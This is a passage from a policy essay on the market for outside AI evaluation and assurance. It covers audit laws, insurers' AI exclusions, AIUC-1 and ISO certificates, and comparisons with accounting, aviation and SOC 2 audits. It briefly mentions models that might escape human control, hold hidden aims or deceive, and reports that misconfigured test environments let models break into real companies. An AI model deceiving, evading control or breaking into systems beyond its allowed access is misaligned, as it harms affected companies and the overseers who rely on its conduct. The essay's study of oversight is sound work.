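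OpenAI published its own proposal in June, which Khan (2026) examines line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The proposal combines annual outside audits, modelled on those in Illinois, with a compulsory CAISI evaluation before the most capable models go on sale. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busy.

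### Cost, box-ticking and immature methods

The cost of audits is a stronger objection for small developers than for large ones. A $5 million audit would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above Illinois's $500 million threshold, and 0.05 per cent for one with $10 billion. Khan warns that audits could make it more expensive for start-ups to reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays. The Illinois threshold avoids most of this problem, but it also exempts small companies whose models may be just as dangerous.

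A more serious worry is that audits will become box-ticking. Khan points out that the audits OpenAI proposes would test whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. A developer that promises little can easily comply. Audit firms that compete on price will also be tempted to use a standard checklist. An annual audit may also soon be out of date. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks, as Anthropic recently did, will release about five between audits. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined.

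The methods may also be too immature to use in a legal test. There is no accepted way to measure whether a model might escape human control, or how close AI is to improving itself without human help. Khan notes that the proposals rely on CAISI and the developers to work out such measurements later, which would give the companies a say in what counts as dangerous. Settling the definitions could take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. If Congress cancelled the state laws before the federal system was ready, neither would work for a time.

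These are good reasons not to make a model's release depend on one doubtful score, but weaker reasons to exclude outside evaluators, because developers make release decisions with the same immature methods. A law could require access, competent evaluators and published reasoning now, and add pass marks for particular risks as the tests improve. Illinois has roughly done this, although its auditors don't have to question the tests themselves.

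*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that focusing on catastrophes, as these proposals do, lets developers' concerns set the agenda and neglects more common harms to workers, customers and people who depend on public services. It proposes that the law require independent checks based on how a company uses AI, so the same model might need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. The law would then cover many more deployers and be much harder to enforce.

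### Could government institutes do the testing themselves?

If a government institute tested every frontier model, private evaluators might lose some of their best customers. CAISI already tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements and that Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their 2024 agreements. An executive order in June 2026 then set up a voluntary government review of powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order gives the review 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft that the industry had opposed.

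Khan makes a good case for letting the government do more of this work. The United States uses private assessors to check cloud services for federal agencies because there are too many services for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers wouldn't need fees from the developers, could use classified information about weapons and hacking, and might be ready sooner than a new industry of licensed private firms.

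As a rough estimate, if five developers each released five models a year, CAISI would have 25 to test. At 30 days each, about two would be under test at any time, although launches often come in clusters. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act draft implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, or $4 million per model if all of it went to testing. That would pay for serious testing. But the same draft would also have CAISI license evaluators, and OpenAI's proposal would have it write standards and measure how fast AI is speeding up its own development. All of these jobs need the same few experts, and developers can pay them much more than CAISI can.

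CAISI's independence would also be imperfect, because it would need to hire people from the companies it tests, and some would expect to go back. It also depends on elected politicians. Axios reports that observers expected CAISI to turn from safety towards speeding up AI after Trump took office, and that a former Anthropic employee was reportedly pushed out as its director after four days. A government may want a domestic company to win a race with China, or may dislike a particular developer. Amodei therefore proposes protection against political favouritism. Private evaluators could publish a different view if officials ignored a danger or invented one.

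Like METR, government institutes need developers' cooperation unless the law gives them a right to test. The June order in the United States left participation voluntary.

Government AI institutes can also create work for private evaluators. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI certify private assessors, develop methods they could use and give grants to new ones. A small specialist wouldn't have to build its own test for hacking ability if it could use a good public one. The UK AI Security Institute already helps fund METR.

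It would make sense for the government to run tests that need classified information, and perhaps a basic test before each major release. Private firms that sell such tests to developers would probably lose some business. The government would be less likely to replace outsiders who spend months inside a developer or audit its compliance, because that work takes many more staff hours. It is even less likely to test every bank's loan assistant or every hospital's chatbot, so deployers that need an outside check will usually have to hire a private firm.

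## Do customers and insurers want outside proof, and do they trust the vendors?

Most organisations that use AI have no legal duty to get it checked. Some pay for checks anyway, because they could lose customers or end up in court if it fails. The developer's own tests only partly help them, since the developer doesn't know what instructions each organisation will give the model, what data it will process or how people will use its answers.

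### An employer buys a screening tool

Suppose an employer buys software that uses a frontier model to read job applications and pick people to interview. The developer has tested the model for bias by swapping men's and women's names on identical CVs, and the scores didn't change. The employer then adds its own instruction to prefer people with an unbroken work history.

The employer checks the effect by running the tool on last year's applications, from 600 men and 400 women. Five per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women have had a career break. The tool rejects everyone who has had a break and picks 30 per cent of the rest, which comes to 171 men (28.5 per cent) and 84 women (21 per cent). The women's rate is 74 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent that Americans commonly use as a warning sign of discrimination. The developer's test was sound, and the model would pass it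 again, because the problem has nothing to do with names.

New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and these audits use a ratio like this one. For *Going pro?*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. Several criticised the New York rule, and one pointed out that it ignores accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a nearly perfect ratio but be useless. The employer should also ask experienced recruiters to judge a sample of applications without seeing the tool's choices, and repeat both tests whenever the model or the instructions change.

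An analyst on the employer's staff could do all of this without sending applicants' personal data to anyone else. An outside firm may know better which groups and job types to compare, and its findings would probably carry more weight if a rejected applicant sued. Such a lawsuit is a real possibility. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a case over Workday's hiring software in which both the employer and Workday could be directly liable for discriminatory decisions. The case became a nationwide collective action in May 2025. Deployers can't count on passing the blame to their supplier. Rosanes recounts in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled.

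### What buyers in defence and security want

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of such buyers. It was produced by the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, with support from Imperial College London, and draws on a review of government guidance and 15 interviews with officials and suppliers held between August and October 2025. There were enough interviews to learn why buyers choose as they do, but too few to estimate how common each choice is.

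Officials wanted assurance because mistakes could kill people or cause miscarriages of justice, because policy required it, and because they didn't trust AI suppliers' marketing. Some said suppliers who made safety claims were marking their own homework. Officials went to outside firms for independence, but also because they lacked skilled staff, money or time. Some thought outsourcing would be cheaper than building their own test facilities, at least at first.

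Organisations with strong technical teams mostly did AI assurance themselves. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were few assurance firms to hire, so they built their own processes. There are more firms now, but the agencies still use outside tools only for certain specialist tasks. In the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence, which have fewer AI experts, several interviewees called outside help "critical". The police had the National Physical Laboratory test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted to a private company.

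Buyers also kept work in-house to avoid vetting new companies. Much of the data is classified, and police forces can't describe their needs to the whole market. They tend to return to the same few vetted firms, and some worry about becoming dependent on them. One interviewee objected to any process in which all the development happened "outside of Crown control".

If this pattern holds elsewhere, much of the demand for outside assurance is temporary. A ministry that hires a firm because it has no AI experts may stop once it has its own, and the intelligence agencies show that a buyer with a good team has little reason to return to outside firms. The wish for independence should last longer, but a deployer's own staff are already independent of the developer, so they can check its claims themselves. The deployer needs an outsider mainly to convince someone else, such as a court, a customer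 or an insurer.

Assurance firms also don't always sell what these buyers need. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that vendors concentrate on frontier AI, while defence and security organisations use many other kinds of system. Some buyers assumed that anything they had bought was already assured. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53 per cent of respondents made a similar mistake, believing that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale, and people who believe this won't ask for proof.

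### What buyers ask for and what they sign

There is much better evidence of what buyers say they want, which comes from interviews, than of what they will pay for, because companies rarely publish their contracts.

Groves and colleagues' interviewees expected companies buying AI to ask for assurance to reduce their legal risk. Two thought demand was strongest in regulated industries, and one of them named banking, healthcare and manufacturing. But most of the interviewees work in assurance and would benefit from this demand. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that customers and procurement teams are pressing companies to demonstrate AI governance, but it also has an interest, because it helped write a standard that would satisfy them. Earlier research that Groves and colleagues cite found that demand for third-party assurance lagged behind supply.

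A few buyers have acted on these wishes. An interviewee at a multinational consulting firm said the firm had asked a small supplier to get certified. The process was intensive, but the supplier could then sell to the consulting firm's competitors too, with one certificate replacing several customers' separate checks. The police also paid for their facial recognition tests. Britain's defence ministry pays QinetiQ to run tests at 16 of its sites under a long-term agreement, though this covers military equipment in general, not just AI.

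A contract that only requires "independent assurance" wouldn't protect the employer in the example, because the supplier could satisfy it by having an outsider run the developer's name-swapping test. The employer would be better protected by a contract that specifies the version of the tool, the applicants to test it on, and the lowest acceptable ratio and accuracy, and that requires a new test after each update.

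### Insurers are excluding AI

An insurer has a strong reason to care about a deployer's tests, because it pays if the system fails. But many insurers currently refuse to cover AI.

Most existing policies don't mention AI, and insurers call this "silent" cover. A company whose chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice might claim under its professional liability policy, and would then argue with its insurer about whether the policy applies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents could be in policies like these, according to Rosanes. The report is from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain if companies stopped relying on their old policies. Its co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

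Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI from general business liability insurance. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three versions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, and the other two each remove part of that cover. In July, a lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were applying to state regulators to use the exclusions, but nobody would know how many had done so until policies came up for renewal.

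By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked theirs (Lucas 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Erin Kenneally, whose new company sells evidence to insurers that want to price AI risks, said most companies haven't bought separate AI insurance either (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

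Some insurers offer explicit AI cover. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI failure with 26 insurance products and exclusions. In about two-thirds of the 1,430 combinations, there was no public position or the product didn't apply. Of the other 461, 53 per cent were claims of cover, 28 per cent were silent and 20 per cent were exclusions. The researchers counted a failure as covered if the insurer advertised cover for it, and they warn that the figure would be much lower if it were based on the policies themselves.

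### When a test pays for itself

An insurer could cover only companies that pass a test, or charge those companies less. Suppose that half the companies wanting $1 million of cover have a 2 per cent chance of a full claim each year, and the other half have a 6 per cent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each one $40,000 a year just to pay the claims. The safer companies' claims average only $20,000 a year each, so they may go without insurance. This is the lemons problem again, but here the seller can't judge the quality of the buyer.

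If a test can identify the safer companies, the insurer can charge them $20,000 instead of $40,000, and those companies gain as long as the test costs less than the $20,000 they save. For $100,000 of cover, the saving is only $2,000. So insurers can probably ask small deployers only for a cheap automated test or a questionnaire, while a hospital group or a bank that wants $50 million of cover could justify weeks of expert work.

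The test also has to predict claims, and insurers don't yet know which tests do. They set car insurance premiums using decades of accident data, but AI agents are new and change every few months. The Casualty Actuarial Society adds that it is often hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why. An insurer may require a test because it is available rather than because companies that pass it have fewer losses.

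### AIUC's certificate and policies

AIUC has gone furthest in linking insurance to testing. The San Francisco start-up launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, according to Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*. According to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, the start-up's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements and 130 controls, with 65 of the controls mandatory and the rest dependent on what the agent does. Some controls are safeguards, such as limits on the data an agent can reach. Others create work for outside evaluators. For example, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says a company must appoint third parties at least every three months to test whether its agent gives harmful or out-of-scope answers.

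AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. An audit firm collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. Schellman was the first to do this, and the British Standards Institution also sells these audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

At least one company has bought a policy this way. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first to have them insured on the basis of AIUC-1, after 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. It said the tests confirmed that its agents were robust enough for business use. The announcement doesn't give the pass rate or the policy's price, payout limit or exclusions, so customers can't tell from it how much protection the policy provides. AIUC says insurers are confident enough in its certificates to offer cover to companies that earn them, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

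ElevenLabs also says that agents built on its platform start up to 75 per cent of the way to certification, and that one customer, which handles property enquiries, finished in four weeks. Presumably much of the evidence can be reused because the safeguards belong to the platform. This makes certification affordable for small deployers, but it also means that the part of certification specific to the deployer, which the employer in the example needed, may be small.

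### Does the insurer have enough to lose?

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance would be better than letting developers choose their auditors, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. In principle, this would improve on the issuer-pays model, in which developers pay their own auditors.

AIUC's founders make the same argument for their company. Zeltser is more cautious in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC wrote the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns more at several stages if more companies pass. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a company could certify a version that only answers questions while its customers use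 one that can also issue refunds.

The founders' argument also depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Leung and colleagues describe AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers put up the money. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC earns commission on these policies and doesn't carry the full risk. AIUC would still suffer if certified agents kept failing, because its partners would leave. But any firm with a reputation to protect has that kind of incentive, and rating agencies had it too.

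Even an insurer that risks its own money pays claims only up to a limit. The largest AIUC policy that Leung and colleagues list has a limit of $50 million. Insurers are therefore likely to pay for tests of data leaks and bad advice, but much less likely to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

Insurers do have one good reason to look at the frontier models themselves. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely have more than 20. If all the losses would come from a single fault in a model that every client uses, there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 claims, or $1 billion. Testing each client's chatbot separately wouldn't reduce this risk much, so the insurer would want evidence about the shared model. Leung and colleagues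 found no public product that covers losses accumulating across insurers' clients in this way. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies could pay out billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on standards, monitoring and pricing, but that catastrophes would need special arrangements such as a mutual fund among developers or government support.

### Can buyers trust the vendors?

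Buyers who can't judge an AI system will often struggle to judge the firm that tests it. The UK government's roadmap says the quality of the assurance sold in Britain is unclear. It cites World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

One problem is that the field hasn't agreed on what a competent firm does. Groves and colleagues' interviewees broadly agreed that assurance takes technical, legal and risk management skills, and that no one person is likely to be expert in all three. But they described such different activities that the researchers found no coherent set they could call AI assurance. Methods for older predictive systems, such as credit scoring, are fairly well established. Those for generative AI are less so, and one practitioner estimated that the methods for testing agents are "80% non-overlapping"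 with those for existing generative models. A firm with ten years of good work on credit scoring may therefore have little relevant experience for testing an agent that moves money.

Vendors also need access to confidential data. The employer's test requires applicants' CVs, and a bank's might require customer accounts. The UK roadmap reports that many assurance providers can't get the information they need, partly because clients worry about confidentiality and security. These worries are reasonable. Irregular's misconfigured test environments let models break into real companies, and METR, whose staff see unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, has disclosed two security incidents. The disclosures count in METR's favour, since a vendor that has never reported an incident may not have looked for one. But they show that secrets can leak even from a leading evaluator. A deployer can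 reduce the risk by having the vendor work on the deployer's own machines, or by using invented records where these are realistic enough.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Buyers who can't assess a vendor themselves often look for a certificate. The best-known one for AI covers compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures that companies use to run their AI work. The certificate shows that a company has such a system, but not that any of its models or products work.

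A company can assess its AI's effects on people on time, file the result, and still sell a biased hiring tool because the assessment was too shallow to catch the bias. Groves and colleagues' interviewees complained that auditors check whether a procedure exists, not whether it is any good. One said you could "build a Walmart" in the gap between the least and the most a company could do to comply.

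ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Three accreditation bodies, including UKAS, have accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer can have some confidence that BSI examined the management system properly. But this process doesn't require anyone to test a model, and stricter rules for certifiers don't expand what the certificate covers.

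| Certificate | What it is about | Who issues it | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | A certification body such as BSI | Whether a particular product works |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC, with evidence from an audit firm | Whether the certified agent is the one on offer, and how it behaves with the buyer's data |
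| Professional certificate | A person's knowledge and skills | Training and professional bodies | Whether that person did this job well |

Zeltser advises buyers to look for both ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the company, and AIUC-1, which covers the agent. This is sensible if the buyer also checks in the report which agent, tools and model version the auditors examined, and asks for the latest quarterly test results.

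### Should Britain certify the testers?

To raise the quality of assurance, the UK government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people. Under its September 2025 plan, a group of professional and standards bodies will write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills the work requires and list the information assurance firms need from clients. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors, whose work is more mature than the rest of the field.

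The government judged the other two options premature. Certifying a method suggests that experts agree on it, but for AI they often don't. Once its method is certified, a firm has less reason to improve it. Certification is also slow. In a survey the roadmap cites, approval under an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products took six months to a year on average, by which time a new AI model might be out of date.

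Findings that Groves and colleagues had published two months earlier support starting slowly. Nearly all their interviewees saw some benefit in certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. The researchers conclude that certification is no "silver bullet". Experienced testers may not bother with it, in which case a certificate could come to mark someone as a novice. A general certificate might also lead its holder to approve a hospital system without understanding medicine. The researchers recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, which the government's skills framework could accommodate.

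Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who break the rules, which a voluntary code doesn't allow. If a firm tells its tester to soften a report for a good client, the risk of losing a licence gives the tester a reason to refuse. Under a voluntary code, the tester mostly has reason to worry about their job. The government's plan is right to define the skills first, but it won't do much for independence until testers can be barred from practising for misconduct.

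Certifying individuals also wouldn't have prevented the Irregular incidents, which came from a misunderstanding between two companies. Firms need good procedures as well as good people, so accrediting firms will probably be worth reconsidering once there are methods to assess them against.

Meanwhile, buyers can test assurance firms. Karner and colleagues suggest trying them on low-risk systems first. The employer in the example could also plant faults in a copy of its screening tool, such as the rule about career breaks, and see how many each of two competing firms finds. The employer would learn more from this than from a certificate, but it would need staff who can plant realistic faults, and the buyers who most need outside help often don't have them.

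## What market structure is likely?

In many industries, in-house checkers know the product better than any outsider, yet these industries have quite different markets for outside checks. Company accounts, aircraft and computer security are the most useful to compare with AI.

### Company accounts

Large companies employ internal auditors to check that their financial controls work. The law also requires companies listed on a stock exchange to hire an outside auditor. The two have coexisted for decades because they serve different readers. Managers and directors use internal audit's findings to run the company, while investors, who can't see the books, rely on the outside auditor's opinion. A strong internal team can make the outside audit cheaper, because the outside auditor can use some of its work after checking it, but the internal team can't sign the opinion. Brundage and colleagues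 likewise consider AI developers' internal audit departments too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance alone.

Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit most large listed companies. There were five until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal. A regulator might now hesitate to shut one down, because the other three would struggle to take on all its clients.

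Large audit firms haven't always done good audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, American inspectors have repeatedly found auditors inattentive to detail and too focused on ticking boxes, and audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", though many people think an audit guarantees there is no fraud. AI auditors will probably face the same misunderstanding if the public takes "this developer followed its safety framework" to mean "this model is safe".

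Financial auditors have thousands of listed companies as potential clients, while AI auditors have only a handful of frontier developers. Financial auditors also have better evidence. They can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has, but nobody can confirm that a model has no hidden aims. And a company closes its accounts once a year, whereas a developer may replace its best model within weeks.

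### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration has to certify that aircraft are safe, but it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. A government could similarly authorise AI developers' in-house teams to certify their own models.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues' summary of the findings, the FAA had delegated more certification work over the years, until Boeing was certifying 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts itself. The employees who did this were supposed to represent the FAA, but in internal surveys 39 per cent reported "undue pressure" from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. When technical experts objected, managers who wanted to keep to the schedule often overruled them. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification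 of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

Boeing's main problem here was pressure on its staff, which hiring better engineers wouldn't have fixed. The FAA also needed its own experts who could tell when Boeing was wrong, and government agencies struggle to match private salaries. Any agency that relied on AI developers' in-house teams would have the same difficulty hiring experts, and probably a greater one, because AI developers pay so well.

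The FAA delegated checks for much of the time in which scheduled flights in rich countries became exceptionally safe, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. But airlines and manufacturers have a strong reason to prevent crashes, because people won't fly if they think it's unsafe. An AI developer's customers may never notice that its model helped a stranger make a weapon. The FAA can also ground an unsafe aircraft, whereas no American agency has comparable power over AI models, so in-house AI teams work with less supervision than Boeing's did.

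### Security tests and SOC 2 reports

Many companies employ security engineers to attack their own systems and still hire outside penetration testers to do the same. Brundage and colleagues write that these outsiders can find critical weaknesses that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed, but that they build on in-house work and can't replace it. A company learns that it has a problem if a tester breaks in, but it learns much less if the tester fails, since a foreign intelligence service might still succeed. The same is true of attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

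Suppliers also buy SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their controls over customer data. A payroll company with 500 clients can send them all the same report instead of answering 500 questionnaires.

Competition on price and speed may be making SOC 2 reports worse. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect audit evidence automatically, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most can't sign the reports because they aren't accounting firms, so some send customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, which competes with these firms, said any five of their reports would be the same apart from the client's logo. Mid-sized accounting firms say they are under intense pressure to cut fees. The vendors argue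 that they make SOC 2 cheaper and more efficient, and pulling records directly from a client's systems is indeed better than collecting dozens of screenshots.

A buyer might choose the worse report to save money. Suppose a careful examination takes 200 hours at $150 an hour, or $30,000, and a template report takes 40 hours, or $6,000. If a customer rejects the report, the company loses a contract worth $100,000 in profit. The careful examination is worth the extra $24,000 only if it makes rejection at least 24 percentage points less likely. If customers mostly file these reports without reading them, the template is the better buy.

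The most serious accusations concern Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused the company of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. According to Development Corporate, an investigation found identical text, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8 per cent of 494 reports. Delve denies generating reports and says it gives templates to independent, accredited auditors. The repeated errors suggest that nobody read the reports carefully, though standard wording is normal in auditing and doesn't prove that the tests weren't done.

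The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has tightened its system of peer review, in which accountants check other firms' work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes new guidance under which a reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as unrealistic deadlines, will often compare about five SOC 2 engagements led by different partners. This can expose copied reports that might look fine on their own. Anyone overseeing AI evaluators could use the same method.

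SOC 2 is probably the best guide to what deployers will be offered. Desai writes that the AICPA and AIUC now jointly offer a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC's certificate and quarterly retesting. The technical tests should make it harder to copy a report from one client to the next, but the pressure on price will be much the same as for SOC 2.

SOC 2 is a poorer guide to the market for testing frontier models. A customer that receives a bad SOC 2 report can reject it, and has reason to because its own data is at risk. Most of the people a frontier model might harm aren't customers and won't be asked to accept or reject a report. Engineers can also usually patch a security hole and check that it is gone, which is much harder with a model's tendency to deceive.

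### What favours large suppliers

A market can become concentrated even when it is easy to enter, as consumer product testing has. Start-ups appear every year to test for new kinds of hazard, according to Brundage and colleagues, but a handful of large organisations still dominate. These organisations can use the same laboratories, engineers and accreditations for many types of product. AI evaluators have similar fixed costs, including secure premises, private test suites and lawyers to negotiate access. A specialist can spread these costs across several developers, and a firm that also tests systems for banks and hospitals can spread some of them across those clients too.

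Classified testing favours firms that already have security clearance, such as defence contractors, whose cleared staff and secure rooms could let them start work well before a new firm could. Secrecy also tends to split the market by country, so there may be several concentrated national markets instead of one global one. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party tests of Chinese models before release, and they warn that legal barriers and rivalry between states may keep foreign auditors out.

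Customers who can't judge an evaluator's work will often choose a name they know. New firms struggle to build a reputation because they need access to unreleased models to show what they can do, and developers prefer to give that access to evaluators with a track record. Experienced staff are also scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the pool at probably a few hundred full-time employees, including those at nonprofits and government institutes. A large firm that hired a hundred of them would employ a big share of the world's supply, and its smaller rivals might not recover.

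Liability has a less predictable effect. An evaluator could earn $1 million for a test and then face a $1 billion claim, so small evaluators may sensibly refuse to test the most dangerous systems, which most need outside testing. A large firm could survive a bigger claim but has more to lose, so it might accept the work only if the contract keeps the scope very narrow. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, as long as victims can still sue somebody.

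Governments can make it easier for small firms to compete. The UK AI Security Institute has published Inspect, a free tool for building and running evaluations, so a new firm doesn't have to write its own. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. A small specialist can avoid other costs by working as a subcontractor to a large firm, which handles the client, the insurance and the paperwork. But the large firm decides how prominently the specialist's findings appear in the report, and each can blame the other if the audit misses something, so Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit.

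### How concentrated is too concentrated?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. If four evaluators have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. A merger of the two smallest evaluators would raise the index to 3,400, while a merger of the largest and smallest would raise it to 3,800.

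The result depends heavily on what counts as the market. If only one of the four evaluators can test for biological risks, a developer that needs such a test faces a monopoly, with an index of 10,000, however many firms can test for other things. By contrast, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) identified 261 accounting firms that do SOC 2 work. If they all had equal shares, the index would be about 38. Their shares are surely unequal, but the SOC 2 market is probably still far less concentrated than frontier evaluation. It has problems with quality all the same, so having many suppliers doesn't guarantee good work.

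### Few buyers

Evaluators of frontier models also have very few customers. An evaluator with two clients that pay equally loses half its income if one leaves, while an evaluator with six loses a sixth. The number of clients per evaluator therefore matters at least as much as the number of evaluators.

Suppose six developers each spend the same amount on outside evaluation, each hires a single evaluator, and the evaluators divide the developers equally:

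| Number of evaluators | Clients of each | Concentration index | Income lost if one client leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1,667 | All |
| 3 | 2 | 3,333 | Half |
| 2 | 3 | 5,000 | A third |
| 1 | 6 | 10,000 | A sixth |

The market with six evaluators is the only one below the 1,800 concentration guideline, but each evaluator in it would go out of business if it upset its only client. The monopolist would risk the least business by being honest, but nobody could compare its findings with a rival's, and any mistake in its methods would affect all six developers.

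Developers could largely avoid this trade-off by each using several evaluators. If all six split their spending equally among the same six evaluators, the index would stay at 1,667 and an evaluator that lost a client would lose only a sixth of its income. But this would take 36 contracts and access arrangements instead of six. With two evaluators per developer, there would be 12, and each evaluator would still depend on two clients.

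In some other fields, an auditor's independence is considered at risk if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An evaluator that works only for six developers that pay equal fees gets about 17 per cent from each, which exceeds even the looser limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. A large consulting firm could meet either limit because most of its income comes from other work. But that other work may be a worse conflict of interest, as with Accenture's business helping companies use Claude. A strict limit on fees could therefore push small specialists out of the market and leave it to firms with other conflicts.

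Evaluators gain bargaining power when the law requires their work and few of them qualify, as may happen when Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

### Mostly in-house testing

The most likely result is a mixture of several kinds of market. In one, developers would do nearly all the testing themselves and hire outside firms only for occasional small jobs. This could happen if Congress overrode state audit laws without replacing them, if AI made in-house testing much cheaper, and if customers kept buying models without asking for outside proof. Developers would save money and keep their secrets. Toolmakers such as Gray Swan could also do well by selling software to in-house teams.

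The main danger is that in-house evaluators would face the kind of pressure that Boeing's staff described, with no regulator like the FAA to limit it. Outside evaluators would also lose practice, so a government that wanted independent tests after a disaster might find nobody able to run them. Early signs would include developers letting embedded evaluators' contracts lapse, publishing less about outside tests, and buying more testing companies.

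### A few large audit firms

Laws that require compliance audits favour firms that already know how to check records at scale. Boards and insurers that want a report from a well-known firm favour them too. Large accounting and consulting firms would therefore gain most, and specialists would work as their subcontractors.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture in September 2026 is the clearest early sign of the likely market structure. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, describes it as the first step in Amodei's plan to slow down AI development, so Anthropic evidently expects more from the firm than a certificate. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire their auditors by the end of December, which will provide another sign. If most of them choose large firms and ask them mainly to review paperwork, the market will look much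 like financial auditing.

A few big firms could pay for better laboratories and resist pressure from any one developer. They could also reduce assessment to a checklist and miss dangers that aren't on it, and a regulator would find it hard to ban one of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For instance, a developer might use a favourable but shallow audit as a defence in court.

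### Specialists funded by donors

METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, already evaluates developers' models without charging them. Nonprofits like it will remain important only if donors keep giving, developers keep granting access, and readers find the reports useful. The public gets expert reports that no customer paid for, and developers gain credibility from work that donors fund. Commercial testers may lose business because it is hard to compete with a respected evaluator that charges nothing.

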